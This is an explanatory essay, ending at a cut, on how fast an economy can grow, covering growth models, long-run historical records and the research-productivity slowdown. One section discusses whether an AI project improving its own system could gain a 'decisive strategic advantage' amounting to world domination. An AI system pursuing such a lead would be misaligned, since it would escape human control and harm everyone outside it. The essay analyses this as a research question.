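# How fast can an economy grow? Evidence on a ceiling, and whether one actor could outpace the rest

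## What a limit on growth would mean

Economic growth is the increase in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. Output per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1900, and countries that were catching up with them, such as Japan and later China, grew much faster for decades. Part of each year's output goes into machines, buildings and research, which increase what the economy can produce the year after. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast this feedback could make an economy grow. Some expect world growth to stay near its recent 3 percent a year, or to decline. Others think machines able to do all human work could make the world economy double every year, or even every few weeks.

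### Capacity and the numbers that stand in for it

A limit on growth would apply to productive capacity, which is what an economy could produce in a year with its present labour, technology and capital (machines, buildings, software and other lasting things used in production). In a recession, actual production falls below capacity as machines stand idle and people look for work. Nobody observes capacity directly, but the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, estimates something close to it called real potential GDP, the highest output that the economy could sustain. Its *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real potential GDP will grow by 2.1 percent a year up to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036.

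Most arguments about growth use an easier number, gross domestic product (GDP). Callen's *Gross Domestic Product*, an International Monetary Fund primer, defines it as the money value of what a country makes for final buyers in a given period. Statisticians leave out intermediate sales so that they don't count flour once at the mill and again in the loaf. Real GDP removes the effect of price rises, and dividing it by population gives output per person. Total output can grow faster than output per person. If the population grows by 1 percent and output per person by 2 percent, total output rises by about 3 percent.

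GDP is an imperfect measure of capacity. It omits unpaid work, such as baking bread for one's family, and doesn't subtract depreciation, the wear and tear on capital. Kroese (2024), in *GDP in the Future*, estimates that subtracting depreciation lowers the average country's output by about 10 to 20 percent, and by more than 30 percent in some countries that depend on mining. A country that pumps its oil faster can therefore report higher GDP while reducing its ability to produce later.

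Spending also doesn't show how much more people got when quality improves, as when this year's computer costs the same as last year's and does twice as much. Statisticians try to correct for this with "hedonic" adjustment, which treats a computer or a car as a bundle of characteristics and compares prices with those characteristics held constant (Conversable Economist, *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI*, 2026). They are often late to adjust. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that the official US price index for telecommunications ran too high by about 2.3 percentage points a year because the agency was slow to include mobile phones.

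Korinek and McKelvey (2026) offer a much larger current case in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They estimate that US spending on computing for AI grew by about 144 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, the physical amount of computing by about 213 percent, and AI output adjusted for quality by more than 2,000 percent. Hardly any of this shows up in GDP beyond the building of data centres. The output estimate is based on how fast the price of a fixed score on AI tests has fallen, and they acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. Much AI output is also an ingredient in other products, as flour is in bread, so a twentyfold rise in it would raise what the economy can make by far less than twentyfold, even if GDP understates the change.

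Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, separates growth that comes from using more inputs from growth that comes from using them better. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) that output of private businesses outside farming rose by 2.6 percent in 2025 while combined inputs rose by 1.7 percent, which leaves 0.8 percent for TFP after rounding. From 1987 to 2025, output grew by 2.9 percent a year and TFP by 0.9 percent, so less than a third of the growth came from getting more out of each unit of input. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.0 percent a year over the same period. It rises faster than TFP because a worker with more machinery produces more per hour even when technology doesn't change. TFP growth is what remains after subtracting the growth in inputs, so it includes the effects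 of economies of scale and of resources moving from one use to another, although people often treat it as a measure of technology.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The doubling time of output is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the yearly growth rate, which gives about 35 years at 2 percent and about 7 years at 10 percent. This formula is exact when growth compounds continuously and slightly off when it compounds once a year. Over fifty years, growth of 2 percent a year multiplies output by 2.7, growth of 10 percent by 117, and growth of 30 percent by about half a million. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the term "explosive growth" for a world economy that grows by more than 30 percent a year, and much of the later debate has kept that threshold. At 30 percent, output doubles about every two and a half years.

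Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. Every doubling takes as long as the one before, and two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size for ever. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises over time. A simple example, which Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses to compare countries, is the hyperbolic equation

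Y(t) = Y0/(1 - kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that sets the strength of the feedback from output to growth. The equation follows from one assumption, that the growth rate equals k times output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take an economy that starts out growing at 2 percent a year. Its first doubling takes 25 years. By then its growth rate is 4 percent, and the second doubling takes 12.5 years, the third 6.25, and so on, each half as long as the last. Growth passes 30 percent in the forty-seventh year. In the fiftieth the denominator reaches zero and output becomes infinite.

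No real economy can reach infinite output in a finite time, so any economy on a curve that predicts this must leave it at some point. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, recalls that an early curve of this kind, fitted to world population, became notorious because it implied an infinite number of people in the early twenty-first century. The earlier part of such a curve can still be accurate even though its end point is impossible. Growth could accelerate for a long time and then level off at a high steady rate, or it could accelerate until the economy ran short of something it could not replace.

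### Limits on size and limits on speed

Hanson, an economist who thinks a much faster era of growth is quite possible, allows that the economy may instead be near fundamental limits to "growth rates or levels". A limit on the level of output restricts how large the economy can ever become, given the matter and energy within reach, while a limit on the growth rate restricts how quickly it can reach that size.

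The case for some limit on the size of an economy is very strong. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites Hanson's calculation that an economy that doubled every fifteen years for ten thousand years would grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 200, while the galaxy holds about 10 to the power of 70 atoms. Percentage growth must therefore fall close to zero eventually. This limit does not determine how fast the economy could grow before then. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If we assume for illustration that output could rise a billionfold before sunlight ran short, it could double thirty times. That would take about a thousand years at 2 percent annual growth, about eighty years at 30 percent, and two and a half years at one doubling a month.

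Vinding goes further and suggests that the fastest growth in history may already be over. The evidence for this is separate, mainly the decline in world growth since the 1960s, so the suggestion could be wrong even if Vinding is right about every physical limit on the economy's size.

### The record, the labour limit and the physical limit

"The fastest possible growth" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

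The record is the fastest growth yet measured, and it differs between frontier and catch-up economies. A frontier economy already uses the best available technology, so it has to invent in order to raise output per person. Davidson puts frontier growth at about 2 percent a year since 1900. Catch-up growth, in which a country adopts technology developed elsewhere, can be several times faster. A record doesn't rule out faster growth, and past records have been broken by wide margins. In Hanson's estimates, the world economy took about nine hundred years to double in the farming era and about fifteen in the late twentieth century.

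The labour limit is the fastest growth possible while production still needs human workers. Growth theorists call an input accumulable if an economy can make more of it out of its own output. Machines are accumulable, but workers are not, at least in modern conditions, because richer societies have not responded to higher output by having more children. Davidson gives the example of a fixed workforce that receives more and more machines. Eventually the workers have as many as they can use, and another machine adds very little. American figures fit this account. From 1987 to 2025, the capital input of private nonfarm businesses grew by 3.4 percent a year and hours worked by 0.9 percent, while output per unit of capital fell slightly. Better technology can still raise output, but people also do the research, and their number grows slowly too. Kroese cites World Bank estimates in which human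 capital, meaning education and health, makes up 64 percent of the world's wealth, broadly defined, and physical capital 31 percent. By that estimate, most of what sustains production cannot be made in a factory. The exact labour limit is unclear, because frontier economies have grown by two percent a year but might have grown faster with higher investment or better policy.

The physical limit is what would remain under full automation, when machines could do every task, including making more machines. The pace of growth would then depend on how quickly the whole set of mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories could build a second set, at first with known engineering and eventually with the best technology the laws of nature permit. Forethought guesses that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AI matches human abilities, and thinks doublings within weeks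 are plausible at the limit of technology. Both estimates are tentative, but if they are even roughly right, the physical limit is so far above recorded growth rates that those rates are a poor guide to it.

Because the limits differ, evidence about one may be weak evidence about another. The world economy has never grown by 30 percent in a year. This is a fair reason to doubt that an economy of human workers could do so, but it is much weaker evidence about an economy that did not need human workers. It would also be a mistake to use the fast doubling time of a machine or a microbe to forecast the growth of a society that still depends on builders, nurses and planning officers.

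All three limits concern whole economies. Parts of an economy often grow far faster than the whole, as AI computing does now. Hanson observes that these parts almost always slow down as the size of the surrounding economy begins to limit them, and that only very rarely has one changed the economy so much that everything else sped up to match.

### Why the limit matters

The question matters because of a worry that one actor could gain overwhelming power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead, in technology and in other respects, a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI project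 might gain such a lead by using its system to improve that same system, and pulling ahead before anyone else could respond. In an online reading group on the book, KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, asked how this differs from investing money to get more money, which nobody expects to cause a sudden explosion.

Vinding answers that the difference is smaller than it looks, because it is the whole economy that improves itself. He takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam: the chipmaker Intel designs each generation of processors on computers that contain the previous one. Intel still did not pull far ahead of the rest of the economy. It relied on suppliers, power and customers that it did not control. On this view, whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can, and if the economy has a low maximum speed, a lone actor probably has one too. A small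 company can still outpace any economy for years by buying machines and hiring workers from the rest of it. The economy's limit starts to constrain the company when it has grown so large that there is not enough left to buy and it must produce its own inputs.

If there is no such limit, or only a very high one, a lead may widen. Suppose two countries follow the hyperbolic equation above with the same k, and one starts at twice the size of the other. When the larger country has doubled in size, it is three times as big as the smaller one, and when it has doubled again, it is five times as big. A cap on the growth rate would restrain this, and a lower cap would restrain it more. If two actors follow the same path a year apart and neither can grow faster than 10 percent a year, the leader is never more than 10 percent larger. If output can double every month, the leader can be about four thousand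 times larger, provided that the follower cannot shorten the delay through trade or copying.

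## The record from prehistory to the present

Estimates of world output go back to the Stone Age, and they show growth speeding up about a hundredfold. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built one of the longest series by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of output per person. In 10,000 BCE, 4 million people produced about $400 each in the prices of 1990, which comes to $1.6 billion. In 2019, 7.6 billion people produced about $9,700 each, or $73.6 trillion in all. Roodman's figures imply these average growth rates, in percent a year:

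| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 1870 to 1913 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 2.09 |
| 1913 to 1950 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| 1950 to 1973 | 1.91 | 2.88 | 4.79 |
| 1973 to 2019 | 1.44 | 1.87 | 3.32 |

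Until the nineteenth century, the world economy grew mostly because population grew. From 10,000 BCE to 1820, total output grew about 460-fold and population 260-fold, while output per person less than doubled. From 1820 to 2019, population grew sevenfold and output per person almost fourteenfold. Total output grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, when world population growth was near its peak and many poorer countries were catching up with richer ones.

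The world average mixes invention at the frontier with catch-up elsewhere, so economists usually use the United States to measure growth at the frontier. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, and Davidson finds only one real interruption, the Great Depression. Roodman starts in 1820 and gets 1.7 percent. American population growth fell over the same two centuries from 2.9 percent a year to 0.7 percent, so growth in total output slowed although growth per person did not. Growth in other rich countries was less steady. In France, output per person grew 1.1 percent a year from 1913 to 1950, 3.9 percent from 1950 to 1973, and 1.3 percent from 1973 to 2019.

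The American and world trends lead to very different forecasts. If the American trend continues, output per person at the frontier will keep growing by about 2 percent a year. World growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, and extending that pattern gives 30 percent within a few decades. To choose between these forecasts, we need to know why growth accelerated, and economists disagree about that.

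### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, attributes the acceleration to the growing number of people who could have ideas. Any number of farmers can use the idea of a better plough at once, and inventing it takes no more work for a million farmers than for a thousand. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

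In Kremer's simplest model, output is

Y = A p^a

where A is the level of technology, p is population, and a is a number below 1. It is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each additional person adds less output than the one before. Kremer then follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises when people have more than they need to subsist and falls when they have less. Better technology therefore leads to more people and leaves each of them no richer. If land accounts for a third of production, a 1 percent improvement in technology ends up supporting 3 percent more people. Finally, technology improves at the rate gp, where g is the inventiveness of one person. Together these assumptions give

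growth rate of population = gp/(1 - a)

which means that population growth is proportional to population. It is the hyperbolic equation of the previous section, with people in place of output.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates that go back a million years. In 1500 the world had about 425 million people, and the population was growing by 0.25 percent a year. By 1960 it was seven times as large, at about 3 billion, and growing eight times as fast, at 2 percent a year. The fit is much rougher over shorter periods because the Black Death, the Mongol conquests and the wars of the seventeenth century each stopped or reversed growth. When Kremer used the data to estimate how strongly growth responds to population, he found that the growth rate was proportional to population raised to the power 1.03, very close to the simple model's exponent of 1.

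The model also predicts that, among regions with no contact with each other, larger ones should have advanced faster because they had room for more people. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre and the most advanced technology. The Americas, with 0.4, had the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, while Australia, with 0.03, was populated by hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates a 1 in 120 chance that five regions would fall into this order at random. That is striking, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

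Bradshaw (2026) finds that the link between population size and population growth broke down in the 1950s, and that from 1962 onwards population growth fell steadily as population rose. Kremer's fuller model allows for this because it assumes that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. Davidson dates the change in the richer countries to about 1880 and argues that it explains why economic growth stopped accelerating there. New ideas still made people richer, but they no longer led to a larger population that could produce more ideas. On this account, the steady economic growth since then reflects the labour limit.

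### A sequence of growth modes

Hanson describes the same history as a few long eras of steady exponential growth with jumps between them. A jump comes in the rare case where one fast-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to set the pace for the whole. Hanson fitted two versions of this idea to two million years of estimated output. One simply adds four growth modes together. The other, which Hanson prefers, has three modes and allows neighbouring ones either to compete or to help each other. These are the doubling times:

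| Growth mode | Four modes added | Three modes interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode, dominant from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the three-mode version, farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. The change from farming to industry was gradual, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. Hanson explains that the world was still in the middle of this gradual change, which is why the doubling time for industry can be as short as 6.3 years when the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years.

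Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that it will speed growth up by about as much as earlier ones did. In the three-mode version, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson takes a third ratio from evolution: the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The abstract of Hanson's later version gives a doubling time of days. The four-mode version gives anything from 18 days to four years. The possible dates for the next mode range from 1963 to 2162, and Hanson considers them less reliable than the speeds.

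A forecast based on three ratios, one of them about animal brains, is weak evidence for any particular speed. The preferred three-mode version also has a poor forecasting record. When Hanson fitted both versions to data up to 1900, the four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. In the three-mode version fitted to all the data, the industrial mode catches up with the older one in 2020. Growth should then have been halfway between the two modes' growth rates, at about 5.5 percent a year, but in Roodman's series world output grew by only 3.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2019. The broader idea, that growth comes in eras and that a new era can be much faster, doesn't depend on these numbers.

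### Acceleration with random shocks

Roodman asks whether one process could account for the whole record, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as lucky stretches within it. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate of Y = s Y^B + d + random shock

where Y is world output, s is the strength of the feedback from output to growth, and d allows for depreciation. B determines how much faster a larger economy grows. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, and we ignore depreciation and shocks, we get the hyperbola again. Any value above zero can take output to infinity in a finite time. Using output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, so that an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast.

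Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) illustrates the economic argument behind the equation with an imaginary economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output a year. If people invest enough to double the labour, capital and skills, output doubles. If they double technology as well, output quadruples. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation it can triple every input, and output rises ninefold. Growth accelerates because higher output allows more investment in every input, including technology and labour. The standard models of the 1950s avoided this result by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates regardless of output.

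The shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that delays an invention by a century also delays everything that would have followed from it. Roodman simulated thousands of alternative histories from 10,000 BCE onwards. In one, output exploded by 3000 BCE, in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE, and the median date was 1527. Simulations that start from actual output in 2019 have a median date of 2047, plus or minus sixteen years, and the chance that output never explodes is practically zero.

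Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. The model omits, among other things, the time people need to adopt an invention and the limited flow of energy from the sun. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity could use up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable in the long run than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or fail.

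The model also fits the past less well than the smooth curve suggests. For a series of dates, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among the simulated outcomes. Output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, so the economy grew much faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier record implied. The four percentiles since 1990 are all low. If the model were right, high and low percentiles would be scattered at random, but a formal test rejects that. The nineteenth century looks like a real break with the past, and something has held growth back since about 1960. World output would have had to grow by more than 10 percent a year from 2019 to reach Roodman's trend line by 2037.

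The population curve that Hanson recalls has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used it to predict, apparently as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate of world population instead peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

### How much depends on the early figures

Historians know very little about output before 1800, and some of what looks like data is assumption. Roodman's figure of $400 per person for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of what people need to stay alive. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated incomes for only a few dates before 1500, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that output per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows output per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death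 became better off. Hanson's series comes from DeLong (1998), who inferred early incomes from population growth. DeLong's estimates show income per person rising from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years CE, while Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall.

The population figures are not much better. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Hanson's figures for the hunting era rely on an estimate of half a million people before 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that the land area and population density behind that estimate implied almost ten million, and the estimate's author accepted that the paper probably contained an error.

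Errors of this size can remove the early acceleration. Kremer's figures give population growth of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and about 0.061 percent from then until 1500. If 255 million people were alive in the year 1, instead of Kremer's 170 million, growth would have slowed from 0.042 percent before that date to 0.034 percent after it. An error of 50 percent is well within the range of plus or minus 75 percent that Roodman uses for that year. Garfinkel concludes that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of acceleration.

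Raising or lowering all of Roodman's figures in proportion to their uncertainty changes the oldest ones by a factor of almost three, but only moves his projected date between 2043 and 2050. Including every year since 1950, instead of one in ten, has a larger effect and moves the date to 2073. Ancient growth was so much slower than modern growth that no plausible error could remove the difference. We can't tell from the early data whether growth rose smoothly or in steps.

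Participants in the debate disagree about which of these to assume where the data can't settle the question. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defends smooth acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable numbers and because growth did rise continuously after 1500, the period with better figures. Roodman, in his reply to Garfinkel, accepts that growth may well come in episodes, but argues that this would not make an explosion less likely, since Hanson's steps also become shorter and faster. That argument depends on the steps continuing, and there would be no series to extend if there was only one great step, as Garfinkel thinks possible.

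### England and the shrinking role of land

English records show what happened during one of these steps. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. Plagues raised wages by killing workers, and a historian could easily mistake those higher wages for productivity growth. After correcting for this, they find no productivity growth before 1600. It then grew by about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and by about 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

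Even the faster of these rates, about half a percent a year, is below the 0.9 percent average growth of TFP in American business since 1987. England's total output accelerated much more than its productivity, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the falling importance of land. In a farming economy, the fixed supply of land limits the output gained from adding workers and tools. Suppose, for illustration, that land accounts for a third of production, labour and capital both grow by 1.5 percent a year, and productivity stays the same. Output then grows by only 1 percent a year. If land's share falls to a tenth because more people work in mills and workshops, output grows by 1.35 percent a year, so growth can speed up without faster invention.

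The English evidence only partly fits Kremer's account. Rapid population growth held wages down in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, as Malthus would have expected. But the feedback was so weak that wages could stay away from subsistence level for long periods, whereas Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts immediately. Three and a half centuries without productivity growth also fit an abrupt start to growth better than a smooth acceleration, although England was a small part of the world and used ideas from elsewhere.

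Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's and Roodman's studies, notes that most papers on long-run growth attribute the Industrial Revolution to a one-off change of this sort, and that such theories give less reason to expect AI to speed growth up. The role of land gives some reason to doubt the second point. The fixed supply of land held output back for thousands of years, and growth rose when production came to depend on land less. If labour is now the input that limits growth, machines that could work without it might have a similar effect, though English history can't show whether they would.

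### What the record implies about a ceiling

In Roodman's table, the fastest century of growth before 1700 was the fifteenth, when world output grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year. Between 1950 and 1973, it grew more than twelve times as fast. This is good evidence against a fixed ceiling near the rates of the past. It is weaker evidence that growth will accelerate again, because there have been only two or three great accelerations and nobody knows how many more are possible.

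The long steadiness of American growth points the other way. The United States became far richer after 1870 and could spend far more on machines, schools and laboratories. According to Davidson, the number of researchers at the frontier has grown exponentially for about eighty years. Yet output per person did not grow any faster, and since the 1970s its growth has tended to slow. Davidson explains this by arguing that ideas become harder to find as technology advances, so keeping growth constant takes ever more researchers. If so, growth depends on how fast the number of researchers can rise, and population limits that as long as researchers are human.

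Roodman finds this explanation less convincing than it looks, because American population growth fell to a quarter of its former rate while output per person kept rising at the same pace. Kremer's work suggests an answer. Countries can use inventions from everywhere, which is why Belgium is rich despite its small population. Progress at the frontier should therefore depend on the number of researchers in all the countries that share ideas, and that number could keep growing after American population growth had slowed.

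The steady percentage may also be partly an accident. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested whether TFP in many countries and periods rose by a constant percentage or by a constant amount, which would make the percentage slowly decline. The constant amount fitted better. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the amount itself had jumped around 1650, 1830 and, most recently, 1930. If this is right, percentage growth at the frontier tends to fade until something raises it again, rather than holding at a natural rate of 2 percent.

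A century and a half of steady growth is also less impressive when measured in doublings instead of years. American output per person has doubled about four times since 1870. In Hanson's estimates, world output doubled seven or eight times in the farming era before industry took over, so an observer in 1700 could have looked back on a longer run of steady growth, counted in doublings, than we can.

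## The productivity slowdown and what it shows

The world economy has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than it did in the two decades before, and so has productivity in most rich countries. One explanation is that growth has passed its peak because the most valuable inventions have already been made. Another is that growth depends on human workers and researchers, whose numbers can't rise fast enough to sustain it. Both explain slow growth today, but only the first implies that growth would stay slow even if machines could take over the work of people.

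### The slowdown in figures

World Bank figures put average world growth above 5 percent a year in the 1960s and at about 3 percent in the 2010s. The economist Jim O'Neill (2020) gives 3.3 percent for the 1980s and 1990s and about 3.5 percent for the 2000s and 2010s, which looks more like a single drop followed by a plateau. Such figures differ partly because statisticians combine countries' output in different ways. MacroScan, an economics website, uses World Bank data that convert each country's output at 2015 exchange rates. This method gives China and India, which grew faster than most countries, less weight than they would have if output were adjusted for what money buys in each country.

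In a 2016 book on American growth, the economist Robert Gordon contrasts the slow productivity growth of 1973 to 1996 with a burst from 1996 to 2004. Output per hour grew by a little under 3 percent a year before 1973 and by about half as much from 1973 to 1996. Growth returned to close to 3 percent from 1996 to 2004, while businesses adopted computers and the internet, then fell to about 1.5 percent from 2004 to 2019. Philippon estimates that trend TFP growth also fell, from about 2.5 percent a year in the late 1940s to about 1 percent sixty years later.

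Gordon regards the burst as an exception and expects growth to return, at best, to its rate between 1973 and 1996. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) summarise the reasoning behind such views, which is that electricity, indoor plumbing and air conditioning each brought a large gain that could happen only once. On this view, the computer may also have made most of its contribution already.

Other leading economies slowed as well. *Why is productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis et al., 2020) attributes most of the slowdown in output per hour to slower growth in TFP and in equipment per worker. Slower TFP growth can itself reduce investment in equipment. Firms replace old machines largely because new ones are better, so they gain less from investing when technology improves slowly.

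### American productivity since 2023

American productivity growth has since recovered. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew by 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Sandy Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the start of 2023 and calculates growth of 2.7 percent a year from then until the third quarter of 2025.

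In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest in six years. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the first estimate for this one was only 3.6 percent. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Revisions to hours worked also change the figures. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours for much of 2024 and 2025, which raised measured productivity growth in those years although output had not changed.

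News reports often connect the recovery with AI. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*, for example, mentions heavy business investment in AI. But output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment, or when firms cut their least productive work. TFP, which accounts for the extra equipment, grew slightly more slowly in 2025 than its average rate since 1987. So through 2025, there was no clear sign that AI had raised efficiency growth across American business.

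Past growth may also be the wrong baseline for judging AI's effect. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet automated work for 150 years while American income per person kept growing by about 2 percent a year. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them. If so, AI could be the latest invention to keep growth near 2 percent for a while, and we would see roughly a return to the post-war average. Jones considers this the pessimistic possibility and also describes one in which AI raises growth substantially.

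### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that invention takes more research effort than it used to. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Many growth models assume that this ratio is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year.

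For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing average TFP growth in each decade by the number of researchers. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing national spending on research, software and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of highly skilled people the money could have hired. That number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, or by 4.3 percent a year. TFP growth fell by a little under half over the same period, so research productivity fell 41-fold. At that pace it halves every thirteen years, so the country has to double its research that often to keep TFP growth steady.

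National figures could mislead if the extra researchers were spread over more products, with the same number as before working on each. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity also fell for most crops and in more than 85 percent of the listed companies in their sample. Each clinical cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. However, cancer research had become more productive in the ten years before 1985, so progress in a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

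The results depend on measuring progress in percentages. A 1 percent improvement to an advanced technology is a larger absolute gain than a 1 percent improvement to a primitive one. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

### From research to growth

The same evidence fits a simple model of invention:

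growth rate of A = c S^λ A^(-β)

A is TFP, S is the effective number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and less than 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. If TFP is to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so growth in the number of researchers must exactly offset the increasing difficulty. This requires

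growth rate of TFP = λ × growth rate of researchers / β

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. TFP then grows by about 1.3 percent a year. Better technology also makes it worthwhile to give each worker more capital. If capital accounts for a third of production, output per worker grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP, or 2 percent a year, which is about the historical US rate.

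Bloom and colleagues estimate β with λ set to 1. The ranges for crops reflect two ways of counting research.

| Technology | Period | Change in research productivity, percent a year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (TFP) | 1930 to 2015 | -5.3 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | -6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969 to 2009 | -9.9 to -6.2 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969 to 2009 | -7.3 to -4.4 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
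| Wheat | 1969 to 2009 | -6.1 to -3.3 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969 to 2009 | -3.4 to +1.3 | -0.9 to 2.5 |

Chips have one of the fastest declines in research productivity despite a very low β, because they have improved so much. With a β of 0.2, each doubling of transistor density raises the number of researchers needed for the next one by only about 15 percent, but 21 doublings raise it about eighteenfold. With a β of 3, keeping growth steady takes eight times as many researchers after a single doubling of TFP. Ideas therefore become harder to find at very different rates in different fields, so the average for the economy could change if its growth came to depend on different technologies.

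The formula also gives a rough value for the labour limit. Research has grown much faster than population because a rising share of workers and spending has gone into it, and that share can't rise for ever. If the share stopped rising and the number of researchers grew by 1 percent a year, TFP growth would eventually fall to about a third of 1 percent a year.

Growth in American research may already have slowed somewhat. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, entirely because research increased. This means research grew by about 2.7 percent a year, well below the long-run rate of 4.3 percent. Dividing 2.7 by 3.4 gives TFP growth of 0.8 percent a year, close to the 0.9 percent that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured since 1987. This is not an independent test, because the estimate of β also comes from American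 TFP, but it shows that slower growth in research could account for weak TFP growth without any change in how quickly ideas become harder to find.

### Fewer ideas, or ideas that do less

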